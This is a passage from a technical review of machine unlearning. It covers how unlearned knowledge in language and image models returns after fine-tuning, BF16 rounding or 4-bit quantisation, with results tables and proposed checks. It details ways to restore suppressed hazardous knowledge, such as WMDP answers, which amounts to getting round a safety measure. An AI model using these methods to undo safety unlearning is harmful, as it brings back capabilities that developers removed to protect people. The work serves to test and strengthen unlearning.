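Fine-tuning on one name restored the other more easily when the two had occurred together more often. The fine-tuning text also had to be related to the forget set. In a further test, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time and gibberish 9% of the time.

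The effect also occurs in very small models. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) made a simple classifier of points on a plane unlearn two groups of points, A and B. Retraining it on B alone restored 93% of its original performance on A. In a language model with a vocabulary of three symbols, the figure was 73%.

Fine-tuning on public text about the same subject can also bring the behaviour back. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, an AI judge gave one model's answers an average score of 5.92 on a scale from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent through LoRA lowered the score to 1.67, and fine-tuning on general text that didn't contain the answers raised it to 5.2. When NPO was used for unlearning instead, fine-tuning raised the score from 1 to 5.08.

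Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearning through LoRA is especially easy to reverse, which would matter for LoRA task vectors, but their scores don't clearly support this. After unlearning by gradient ascent on all the weights, the score recovered from 1.27 to 6.2, a larger rise than with LoRA, though those figures may come from a different model.

The result can also depend on the scoring method. Hu and colleagues easily reversed RMU when they tested the model with multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't effectively restore the answers when they asked it to complete sentences.

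It is an open question whether subtraction leaves the links between words in place. Fine-tuning on a text strengthens those links, so a task vector from a model that had not been trained on the text before should contain them, and subtracting it should weaken them. A vector from a model that had already learned the text well may contain very little of them. This is an inference from how the vectors are made, and a test like the one with the names could check it.

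### Fine-tuning on data without the forgotten material

Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the retain set alone can bring the behaviour back. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, which gave them a true reference model. One forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. A model trained without these pictures classified about 50% of them correctly, because it had learned from the other airplane pictures.

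Several unlearning methods also lowered accuracy on the forget set to around 50%, so they appeared to match retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set, which contained no pictures from the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The unlearned models must therefore have kept information about the pictures that the retrained model never had.

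This happened only with unusual pictures. Unlearned and retrained models behaved similarly on typical ones, because a classifier can recognise an ordinary airplane without having seen that particular photograph. A relearning test therefore needs forget items that the reference model gets wrong reasonably often.

Khan and Sohel fine-tuned three unlearned versions of the language model Llama 3 8B on data unrelated to the forget set. They used 200 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. The first version had been unlearned with gradient ascent. The second used SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs away from the original's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. The third used SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. The table shows accuracy on questions about the forgotten TOFU authors.

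| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.436 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.113 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.222 |

Alpaca contains nothing about TOFU's invented authors, so the models can't have learned the answers from it. But Khan and Sohel didn't give a reference model the same fine-tuning, and they don't report accuracy on the retain set afterwards. With scores as low as 0.028, the unlearned models probably weren't even making plausible guesses, so some of the rise may only mean that they had started to answer in normal sentences again. That probably doesn't fully explain the increase to 0.436, but it could explain the increase to 0.113.

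Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and a reference model on TOFU's retain set, on its forget set and on both together. The table gives extraction strength (exact recall of answers) on the forget set, averaged over three forget-set sizes. Selective Pruning and FRP both delete weights.

| Model | After unlearning | After retain data | After forget data | After both | Utility after unlearning | Utility after both |
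|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.596 | 0.597 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 | 0.199 | 0.598 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.600 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.601 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 0.520 |
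| FRP | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.384 | 0.463 |

The reference model barely changed, so it learned very little from the fine-tuning. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the other model, and fine-tuning on both sets completely restored its general ability. This repair doesn't explain the recovery on the forget set, because the reference model has the same utility but an extraction strength of only 0.071, compared with 0.401 for the repaired model. RMU's 0.742 is about as high as the value Cai and colleagues measured in a similar model before unlearning.

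After unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set brought back more of the forgotten answers than fine-tuning on the forget set did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. The model probably had to regain its general ability first, and fine-tuning on the forget set alone restored only part of it. A developer who tested this model only by fine-tuning it on the forget set would have underestimated the risk from ordinary fine-tuning.

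### Distance and alignment as predictors

Predicting recovery from the weights could save the time needed to run all these tests. Siddiqui and colleagues found that an unlearned model resisted relearning better when its weights were further from the original's, measured by L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight). They also found that the forgotten material was easier to bring back when linear mode connectivity held between the original and unlearned models. A plausible reason is that the original weights also work well on the retain set, so training on that set can move a nearby model back towards them.

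Chen and colleagues object that distance measures how far the weights moved but not which ones moved. Random noise can move a model's weights a long way and leave the model useless, yet it would look very robust if judged by distance alone.

Measurements by Tang and colleagues also cast doubt on using a model's distance from the original to judge its resistance to relearning. They compared the total weight change from training in different image classifiers. Two models retrained separately without the forget set differed by 72–73% of the size of that change, and the original model, which was trained on the forget set, differed from a retrained one by 75%. Most of the distance between an original and a retrained model therefore comes from randomness in training. A retrained model resists relearning because it was never trained on the forget set, and its distance from the original is little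 evidence of that.

Chen and colleagues propose a different score, the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG). It asks whether the edit fell on weights that matter more to the forget set or to the retain set. Each weight W_ij in a layer multiplies an input j, and the score compares how strongly that input is active on the two kinds of text:

F_ij = |W_ij| × x_j^f / x_j^r and R_ij = |W_ij| × x_j^r / x_j^f

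Here x_j^f is the size of the input's activations on the forget set and x_j^r is their size on the retain set. The full formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. F is large for weights that matter mainly to the forget set, and R for weights that matter mainly to the retain set. If D is the table of squared weight changes, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is cosine similarity. A high score means that the edit is concentrated on weights that the forget set uses and the retain set doesn't.

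The gradient for a weight W_ij is proportional to the activation of input j. If the retain set never activates that input, fine-tuning on the retain set can't change the weight, so an edit to it will survive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker when the fine-tuning data includes part of the forget set, because that text activates the same inputs.

They tested the score on 30 unlearned models that still worked, fine-tuning each on forget and retain data together. The rank correlation with the amount of recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

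FRAG is much less informative about methods that change nearly every weight a little. For the 1-billion-weight Llama, the two versions of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU scored between 0.000 and 0.004, compared with 0.393 for Selective Pruning and 3.159 for FRP. (A difference between two such cosines can't exceed 1, so the published scores must be on a larger scale.) Among those four methods, average recovery even ran opposite to what FRAG predicts, with RMU scoring highest and recovering most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely.

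They built forget–retain pruning (FRP) on this idea. It ranks the weights in each row of a matrix, favouring those with high F, low R and large size, and sets the top ones to zero. Of the methods they tested on TOFU, FRP allowed the least recovery, but it lowered utility from about 0.60 to 0.38. A gentler setting kept utility at 0.49, but extraction strength rose from 0.099 to 0.201 after fine-tuning on both sets.

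The same trade-off appeared on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. FRP lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain data left it at 41.7%. RMU lowered it only to 47.9%, and the same kind of fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. But FRP also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general exam, by 12 points.

### Applying the predictors to subtraction

Neither Siddiqui and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested subtracted models, so applying their accounts to an edit of −λτ is inference. The edit moves the weights by λ times the length of τ, so on the distance account a larger λ or a longer vector should make the unlearning last better. This conflicts with the bound from Zeng and colleagues, which limits the side effects of subtraction by keeping task vectors short. Distance also can't be sufficient for unlearning, because in the original CLIP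 experiments a random vector as long as the task vector moved the model just as far and left most of the target skill intact.

When τ is subtracted, FRAG gives the same score for every λ, because cosine similarity ignores size. Adding τ, which strengthens the unwanted behaviour, would also get the same score as subtracting it, because squaring the changes removes their signs. FRAG can therefore help a developer compare two task vectors, but not choose λ or confirm that the edit worked.

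Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so an ordinary task vector would probably score close to zero, as gradient ascent and NPO do. On Chen and colleagues' account, its effects should then be easy to reverse. Tang and colleagues' measurements also suggest this. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the main directions of a classifier's activations on tree images lay within the directions of its activations on the other images. The overlap was 0.8–1.0 in the early layers and still 0.4–0.6 in the last block. Fine-tuning on other images would therefore alter many of the weights that a subtraction had changed.

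Chen and colleagues' method shrinks the parts of the edit that both kinds of image share. If they are right, the unlearning should survive fine-tuning better than it does with a plain task vector, at least when the fine-tuning uses the retain set.

The approximation used earlier to explain why subtraction can be selective also suggests how fine-tuning on the retain set might undo it. If the original model is already well trained on the retain set, its gradient there is close to zero. Subtracting λτ then raises the retain-set loss by about ½λ²k, where k = τᵀHτ measures how sharply that loss curves in the direction of τ. After the subtraction, the loss falls in the direction of τ with a slope of about λk, so training on the retain set adds some of τ back.

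Side effects would therefore make a subtraction easier to reverse. If the edit harmed performance on the retain set, fine-tuning on that set would bring back part of the unwanted behaviour as it repaired the harm. Without any harm, k would be zero and the fine-tuning would not undo the edit. Real fine-tuning can also repair harm by changing the weights in other directions, so it may restore less of the behaviour than this analysis predicts.

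In the same approximation, each training step undoes a fixed fraction of what remains of the edit, regardless of λ. A larger λ therefore leaves more to undo before the behaviour returns. How much more depends on the value of λ at which the behaviour first disappeared.

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) looked for that point in language models unlearned by gradient-based methods and RMU. They tested models at regular intervals along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. Models along much of the line behaved almost like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only after a threshold. Word-for-word recall tended to fall earlier than the ability to answer questions.

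For a subtracted model, the points on this line are the models with smaller values of λ. Suppose the unwanted behaviour disappears at λ = 0.4. If the developer stops at 0.5, undoing a fifth of the edit would bring the behaviour back. At 0.8, fine-tuning would have to undo half of the edit, though the side effects would also be larger. The developer can find the threshold by testing a range of values, which requires no further training, and then run the relearning test at several values above it.

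## How rounding changes a small weight edit

After choosing λ, a developer saves the edited weights, usually in a 16-bit format, and other people may later quantise them to 8 or 4 bits. Each step rounds every weight, and the edit to a single weight is often smaller than the rounding error. Whether the edit survives depends on how these errors add up over millions of weights. Most published measurements come from ordinary fine-tuning or gradient-based unlearning, so the results below for subtraction are mainly calculated.

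### Saving the edit in 16 bits

Suppose a model stored in BF16 has a weight of about 0.02, and the edit subtracts 0.00003. BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so the edit moves the weight only a quarter of the way to the next value, and saving in BF16 rounds it back to where it started. FP16 values there are about 0.000015 apart, so the same edit moves the weight by two steps. In general, rounding to BF16 erases any change smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights changes up to 1/256, according to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026).

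These losses don't average out over many weights. *Draw Once* (2026) points out that every weight in a BF16 model is already a BF16 value, so it starts half the gap between adjacent BF16 values away from the nearest rounding boundary. If the edit subtracts 0.00003 from a thousand weights near 0.02, all thousand round back to their original values.

The scale λ can make rounding errors worse. If a developer computes τ from two BF16 checkpoints, its smallest nonzero entries are one BF16 step. With λ = 0.4, the edit to such a weight is 0.4 of a step, so saving in BF16 leaves the weight unchanged. With λ = 0.6, the edit rounds up to a whole step, as if λ were 1. A developer who tries several values of λ on the saved model could therefore see a sudden jump in forgetting at λ = 0.5 that comes from rounding, not from how the model stores the behaviour.

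Many entries of real task vectors are small enough to disappear when the weights are rounded to BF16. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured the weight changes in released models after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer some answers to others. In three models, 67–79% of the weights had the same BF16 value before and after. Shiromani also repeated the DPO training of a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model with the weights in FP32. Rounding the result to BF16 left about 48% of the weights identical to the starting checkpoint.

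Losing that many small changes may not matter much. Shiromani measured how strongly the weight change affected the model's outputs, relative to a random change of the same size, and rounding altered this ratio by only 3%. But this test added the weight change at full size rather than subtracting it. Scaling the change by a λ below 1 shrinks every entry, so more of them fall below half a rounding step.

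### Rounding during fine-tuning

The number format also matters when the developer makes τ. Many training programs do the arithmetic in BF16 but keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, where small updates can add up. Without that copy, the program rounds the weights after every step, and a weight can stay unchanged through hundreds of updates in the same direction. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) showed that this limits how well a model can learn, whatever the learning rate.

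Shiromani fine-tuned a small Qwen model for 600 steps without keeping an FP32 copy of the weights. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, 99% of the weights never changed. At ten times that rate, 90–91% never changed, and at a hundred times, 36–46%. The weights that did change were the smallest in magnitude, because BF16 values are closer together near zero.

Unlearning programs often have this problem. In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) examined seven public code repositories and found that five train without an FP32 copy of the weights by default on a single GPU. With the two most widely used benchmark programs, 83–95% of the weights did not change. These figures are for gradient-based unlearning, but a task vector made with the same settings would also have zeros where rounding left weights unchanged.

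A developer can avoid most of these losses by fine-tuning with an FP32 master copy, computing θ − λτ in FP32 and rounding only once, when saving. The developer can then count how many weights in the saved file differ from the original weights in the same format. If τ has nonzero entries for 90% of the weights but only 20% of them changed, rounding has erased most of the edits. Tests of forgetting should use the saved file, not the FP32 model still in memory.

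Switching to FP16 preserves smaller edits but isn't always possible. In early experiments with a 397-billion-weight Qwen model, *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that FP16 training often produced numbers too large for the format. The choice of format may also make little difference to methods that train long enough. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) ran gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU in both formats and got strong forgetting and badly damaged text each time.

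### The same-bin argument

Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits is much coarser. In the simplest version, each weight w in a block becomes

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

For a block whose largest weight is 0.08, the step size Δ is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Weights that round to the same value form a bin. At 4 bits, the weights in the bin from 0.015 to 0.025 all round to 0.02.

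Zhang and colleagues use these bins to explain why quantisation can bring back material that gradient-based unlearning had suppressed. Unlearning methods use low learning rates and retain-set regularisation to protect the model's other abilities, so they change the weights very little. Most weights therefore stay in the same bin, and the quantised unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantised original, which retains the material. With 8 bits the bins are 16 times narrower than with 4, so more of the changes move a weight into a different bin.

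Changing a weight by more than Δ always changes its quantised value, but a much smaller change can too if it crosses a rounding boundary. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, say the change has to be larger than Δ. With Δ = 0.01, subtracting 0.0001 from a weight of 0.0234 has no effect, because both values round to 0.02. Subtracting 0.0001 from 0.02505 moves it across the boundary at 0.025, so its quantised value drops from 0.03 to 0.02, a hundred times the intended edit.

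In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a similar argument for the NF4 format. They found that the average weight change from several gradient-based methods was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest bin, and concluded that these changes round to zero. But the quantiser rounds the weights, not the changes, so whether a change survives rounding depends on the weight's position in its bin as well as the size of the change.

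### Testing the argument

If the weights are spread evenly within their bins, rounding preserves the intended edit on average. Subtracting δ from a weight moves it to the next bin down only if it started within δ of the lower boundary, which has probability δ/Δ for δ smaller than Δ. When a weight crosses, its quantised value falls by Δ, so the average fall is (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ.

If a million weights are each edited by δ = 0.0001 and the bins are Δ = 0.01 wide, about 1% of the weights, or 10,000, change bins. Each of these moves by 0.01, and the other 99% keep their quantised values. The total change is about 100, the same as without rounding. If the weights' positions in their bins are independent, chance changes this total by only about 1 either way.

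Rounding adds a lot of noise to the edit. The change in the quantised weights is ten times as long as the original edit, and its cosine similarity with the edit is only 0.1. But most of the extra length points in directions unrelated to the edit, so an effect that depends on many weights can still survive rounding. Yuan and Yuan use the same reasoning to estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights that change bins, which would be about 100 here.

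A large overlap between the bins of two models doesn't prove that the models behave alike. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured this overlap for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 after gradient ascent with retain-set training on MUSE News. The average weight change was 0.0000297, and 83% of the weights hadn't changed. The table compares the share of weights that changed bins with δ/Δ, calculated from that average change.

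| Precision | Step size Δ | Weights that changed bins (%) | Predicted by δ/Δ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | less than 0.01 | 0.01 |

Mishra and Mehreen found that after 4-bit quantisation, the unlearned model scored 24.4 for word-for-word continuation of the forget set and the original scored 36.2. Much of the forgotten text had come back, but the two models still behaved differently. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that the quantised unlearned model is functionally indistinguishable from the original.

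They also computed their overlap figures with a single step size for the whole model. A few very large weights made that step 0.268, more than twenty times the step in the example above. Practical 4-bit formats give each block or row of weights its own step, so the edit would move more weights into a different bin.

The derivation doesn't explain why several teams have measured strong recovery of the unlearned behaviour at 4 bits. If it held for real models, quantisation would make unlearning noisier but wouldn't systematically undo it. Either the weights and edits are spread less evenly than the derivation assumes, or something else brings the behaviour back. In the 8-bit row, more than four times as many weights changed bins as predicted, which suggests that the spread is uneven.

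### Edits trapped near zero

Yuan and Yuan trace the unevenness to BF16 training. At a learning rate of 0.00001, they calculate that weights above about 0.004 in magnitude stay frozen early in training, while smaller ones can move but can't grow past that limit. Nearly all of the unlearning therefore happens in weights between −0.004 and 0.004.

With Δ = 0.01, the 4-bit bin around zero runs from −0.005 to 0.005, so a weight that moves from 0.003 to 0.001 is rounded to zero both before and after the edit. If every edited weight stays inside this bin, quantisation erases the whole edit, and averaging over millions of weights can't recover it. At 8 bits the bin around zero is about 0.0006 wide, and the same weight crosses several boundaries. The same-bin argument therefore depends on where the edited weights lie as well as on how small the edits are.

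Yuan and Yuan tested the explanation by changing only how the program rounded weights during unlearning. Stochastic rounding sends a value up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so the rounded values average to the original. They used NPO with retain-set training to unlearn the MUSE News articles from a 7-billion-weight Llama 2, then quantised the model to a 4-bit floating-point format. After quantisation, the score for word-for-word continuation was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding.

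Stochastic rounding had also moved the weights about 2.5 times as far, so part of the improvement could come from the larger edit. Yuan and Yuan therefore repeated the comparison with models from earlier in training. Quantisation raised the score by about 25 points with ordinary rounding and about 2 with stochastic rounding. The edits still differed in size by 79%, and Yuan and Yuan accept that size contributes to the result.

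They didn't test task-vector subtraction, but a subtracted model could have the same problem. If the developer fine-tunes at a low learning rate without an FP32 copy of the weights, most of τ's nonzero entries will be on small weights. Saving in BF16 has a similar effect even if τ is complete. Suppose the edit subtracts 0.00003 from every weight of a BF16 model. Saving the result in BF16 erases the edit for weights above about 0.008 in magnitude and preserves it for most smaller ones. If someone then quantises the saved model with Δ = 0.01, the bin boundaries are at ±0.005, ±0.015, ±0.025 and so on. The weights that changed can cross only the two boundaries nearest zero, so much of the edit disappears.

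Quantising directly from the FP32 result avoids the intermediate rounding to BF16. But the developer often releases a BF16 file, which someone else then quantises.

Rounding can also enlarge a small edit. *Draw Once* found that about 6.2% of the BF16 weights in each of nine models fall exactly halfway between two values in an 8-bit floating-point format. For those weights, the smallest change in the right direction moves the quantised value by a full step.

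### Sharpness

The other main explanation is that unlearning may have found a small region of weights where the model forgets, surrounded by weights where it remembers. Any disturbance large enough to push the model out of that region, whether from quantisation or random noise, would then bring the behaviour back, even if the two models did not fall into the same bins.

Khan and Sohel support this idea with a bound on how much quantisation can change the loss on the forget set. Write L for that loss, θ_u for the unlearned weights, θ_q for the same weights after quantisation, and r for the distance between the two. If κ is the steepness of the loss at θ_u and S limits its curvature, then

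|L(θ_q) − L(θ_u)| ≤ κr + ½Sr²

A steep loss makes the right-hand side large, and 4-bit rounding makes r about 17 times as large as 8-bit rounding does. But the bound only limits how far the loss can move, in either direction. If the loss after unlearning is 5 and the right-hand side is 2, the loss after quantisation can be anywhere from 3 to 7. A fall would mean recovery, but the loss could also stay at 5 or rise.

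Khan and Sohel go further and argue that successful unlearning forces recovery, but this doesn't follow from their bounds. They correctly show that if unlearning raised the loss by M while moving the weights by at most ρ, the loss must have had a slope of at least M/ρ somewhere along the way, and at the end κ must be at least M/ρ − Sρ. (If this is negative, it gives no information.) They then put this minimum for κ into the cap and treat the result as a minimum amount of recovery, but a higher cap on the change doesn't make the change larger.

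To get a minimum, Khan and Sohel would have to show that rounding pushes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Random rounding errors mostly don't, because in a model with 8 billion weights a random disturbance typically has only about 1/90,000 of its length along any given direction, including the one in which the loss falls fastest. In one of their tests, quantising a merged model that had undergone gradient ascent lowered its accuracy on the forget set from 0.070 to 0.014.

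The sharpness argument is stronger when it is based on curvature. If the unlearned model sits on a narrow peak of the forget-set loss, most directions lead downhill, so even random rounding errors lower the loss on average. Gradient ascent increases that loss and could plausibly end on such a peak. Subtraction moves the weights in a straight line by an amount the developer chooses, so there is no particular reason to expect it to end on a peak, though this appears to be untested.

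Both explanations predict that 4-bit quantisation does more harm than 8-bit, so comparing the two precisions can't show which explanation is right. The developer can help to separate them by adding random noise to the edited model, matched in size to the rounding error in each layer, and repeating this with several random seeds. If the behaviour returns with the noise, the forgetting was fragile in general. If it returns only after quantisation, rounding is probably cancelling the edit itself.

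### The bin-change fraction

A direct way to check for cancellation is to quantise the original and edited models and measure the bin-change fraction, which is the share of weights whose bin differs between the two. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) states that a weight stays in its bin exactly when w/Δ rounds to the same whole number before and after the edit. This check requires no training or forget set, but it does require the original weights and the quantiser that people will use.

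The measured fraction is informative only when compared with the fraction expected if the weights were spread evenly within their bins. That expected fraction is the average of λ|τ_i|/Δ_i over all weights, counting any value above 1 as 1, where τ_i is the entry of τ for weight i and Δ_i is the step size in its block. For the million weights in the example, the expected fraction is 1%, so a measured value near 1% would not indicate a problem. A value of 0.01% would mean that far fewer edits than expected move a weight into a different bin.

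Quantised weights can also change without changing bins. If an edit lowers the largest weight in a block from 0.0800 to 0.0792, Δ falls from 0.0100 to 0.0099, and a weight in the fifth bin above zero goes from 0.0500 to 0.0495. It is therefore worth comparing the quantised values as well as the bin numbers. Yuan and Yuan do this with a ratio that measures how much of the edit remains along its original direction:

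P = ⟨Q(θ_new) − Q(θ), θ_new − θ⟩ / ‖θ_new − θ‖²

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of changes entry by entry and adding the results. P is 1 if quantisation preserves the edit on average and 0 if it erases it. In the example with a million weights, P is 1 even though 99% of the weights stay in their bins. If every edited weight stays in the bin around zero and the step size hasn't changed, both P and the bin-change fraction are 0.

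The behaviour could return even when P is near 1. The noise could undo the forgetting if it is fragile, and P counts every weight's edit equally, however much that weight matters to the behaviour. A value near 0 is more informative, because it means the quantised model contains almost none of the intended change.

### Rounding the task vector instead

Quantising a task vector is different from quantising an edited model. In *Task Vector Quantization for Memory-Efficient Model Merging*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the original model in full precision and rounded only the task vectors, to reduce the memory needed to store many fine-tuned versions of the model.

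Quantising a task vector introduces less error than quantising the fine-tuned weights at the same bit width, because the task vector's values cover a range about a tenth as wide. An N-bit quantiser divides the range into 2^N − 1 equal steps, and the error is at most half a step. For weights between −0.08 and 0.08, a 4-bit step is about 0.0107, so the error can reach 0.0053. For a task vector between −0.008 and 0.008, the step is about 0.00107 and the error is at most 0.00053.

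Kim and colleagues tested both approaches on the smallest CLIP model from the original task-vector experiments. The table shows average accuracy on eight image tasks, first for separate fine-tuned models and then for one model with all eight task vectors added.

| What they rounded | Bits | Separate models (%) | All eight vectors added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 90.5 | 69.2 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 8 | 90.4 | 68.1 |
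| Fine-tuned weights | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Task vectors | 4 | 90.5 | 69.1 |
| Task vectors | 3 | 90.7 | 71.2 |
| Task vectors | 2 | 83.5 | 62.1 |

The collapse to 4.2% is worse than usual for 4-bit models, since quantisers that use a separate step size for each small block of weights do much less damage. The results for task vectors are more useful here. Rounding every entry to one of 16 values, or even 8, did almost no harm, so the exact size of each entry matters little.

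These experiments added task vectors, but subtraction has the same limit on the error, multiplied by λ. A developer could therefore store τ in 4 bits, subtract it from full-precision weights and probably get nearly the same edit. If someone then quantises the edited model, the step size again depends on the model's largest weights rather than on the narrow range of τ, so small edits can disappear. The developer could avoid this second rounding by storing the quantised original and the quantised τ in separate files and subtracting τ when the model runs, but anyone with both files could undo the unlearning by leaving out τ.

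## Testing the edited model after quantisation

The arithmetic of rounding can show that an edit is at risk, but only a test can show whether the behaviour comes back. The test needs no further training once the developer has three models to compare:

1. Save the edited model in the format that users will download. If the edit is a LoRA adapter, merge it first, unless users will get the adapter as a separate file.
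2. Quantise the edited model, the original and the reference model with the same program and the same settings.
3. Score all three on the forget set and the retain set, before and after quantisation.
4. Record the quantiser, the number of bits, the group size and whether the file contains a merged adapter.

The group size is the number of weights that share one step size. Smaller groups usually have finer steps, which preserve more of the edit. Two developers who both report "4-bit quantisation" may therefore have run quite different tests if they used different group sizes.

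### Why the test needs three models

Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent with a KL-divergence penalty to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget the Harry Potter novels in MUSE Books, then rounded its weights to 4 bits. The table shows word-for-word recall of the novels and scores on questions about the retain set.

| Model | Recall, unquantised | Recall, 4 bits | Retain set, unquantised | Retain set, 4 bits |
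|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

Before quantisation, the unlearned model behaved as if it had never been trained on the books. At 4 bits, its recall rose to 75.6. Such coarse rounding damages any model, and the quantised original scored only 85.3, so the unlearned model had regained nearly all the recall that survived rounding. The reference model, whose score shows how much of the text a model can guess, hardly changed when quantised, so rounding alone does not raise recall.

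The three scores can be combined into the share of the forgotten material that is present:

R = (edited − reference) / (original − reference)

All three scores must be measured at the same precision. For the unlearned model, R is about −2% before quantisation and (75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6) = 86% after. R is unreliable when the original and reference models score almost the same, because a small error in any of the three scores then changes it a lot.

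The retain-set scores also guard against mistaking a broken model for one that has unlearned the forget set. A broken model reproduces none of the forget set at any precision, so it passes a test on that set alone.

### The first demonstration

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on six gradient-based methods, none of which is task-vector subtraction, using MUSE's published models. They quantised the models to 8 and 4 bits by rounding each weight to the nearest available value, and left out 2 bits because 2-bit models perform too badly to be useful. The table shows word-for-word recall of the forget set.

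| Model | News, unquantised | News, 8 bits | News, 4 bits | Books, unquantised | Books, 8 bits | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | – | 18.5 | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
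| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At 8 bits, recall in the unlearned models stayed within about a point of its unquantised value. At 4 bits, it rose for every method except plain gradient ascent, which had damaged the model so badly that it scored zero on the retain set too.

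Gradient ascent with retain-set training looks fairly robust on Books, where its recall of 17.9 gives an R of only 6%. But quantisation raised its score on questions about the novels from 2.9 to 33.7. The quantised original scored 36.8 and the quantised reference model 24.1, so R on this measure is 76%. A developer who checked only whether the model could recite the books would have missed most of the recovery.

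Rounding also undid most of the damage that unlearning had caused. On News, gradient ascent with the KL penalty had lowered the retain-set score from 55.2 to 23.1. Quantisation usually lowers such scores, but here it raised the score to 45.8, close to the quantised original's 48.2. Membership inference could also detect the forget set again. MUSE's privacy score is zero when an attack does as well as it does on the reference model, and strongly negative when the attack easily recognises the forget set. For NPO with retain-set training on News, quantisation changed the score from 107.2 to −99.8, the same as for the original. These results fit better with rounding having cancelled much of the edit than with it having only disturbed a fragile kind of forgetting, which wouldn't necessarily have reversed the edit's other effects.

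The Books figures need some caution because two tables in the same paper disagree. For gradient ascent with the KL penalty, the second table gives an unquantised recall of 23.8 instead of 13.0 and a retain-set score of 51.9 instead of 33.7, though the 4-bit recall is 75.6 in both. Two of the NPO rows differ similarly. The recovery is large with either set of figures, but on Books it's unclear whether there was any damage that rounding could have repaired.

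Zhang and colleagues report that, before quantisation, models unlearned with the four methods that use retain-set regularisation kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% at 4 bits. Dividing each recall and question score in their table by the original's score at the same precision gives similar averages, 23% and 86%. Dividing the 4-bit scores by those of the *unquantised* original gives only 62%, so the 83% seems to be relative to the quantised original. These averages also count correct guesses as retained knowledge. The same calculation gives 38% before quantisation and 50% at 4 bits for the reference model, which never saw the forget set, so the unlearned models went from well below the reference model to well above it.

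More careful quantisers didn't help. GPTQ and AWQ use sample texts to reduce the error that rounding causes in a model's outputs. On News at 4 bits, recall after gradient ascent with the KL penalty was 33.2 with GPTQ and 33.7 with AWQ, compared with 33.8 for plain rounding. The largest difference for any method was about four points. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sample texts are general ones, such as Wikipedia articles, so the procedure does nothing specific to preserve forgetting. Matching the unquantised model's outputs on these texts doesn't ensure a match on unlearned material, such as the Harry Potter books.

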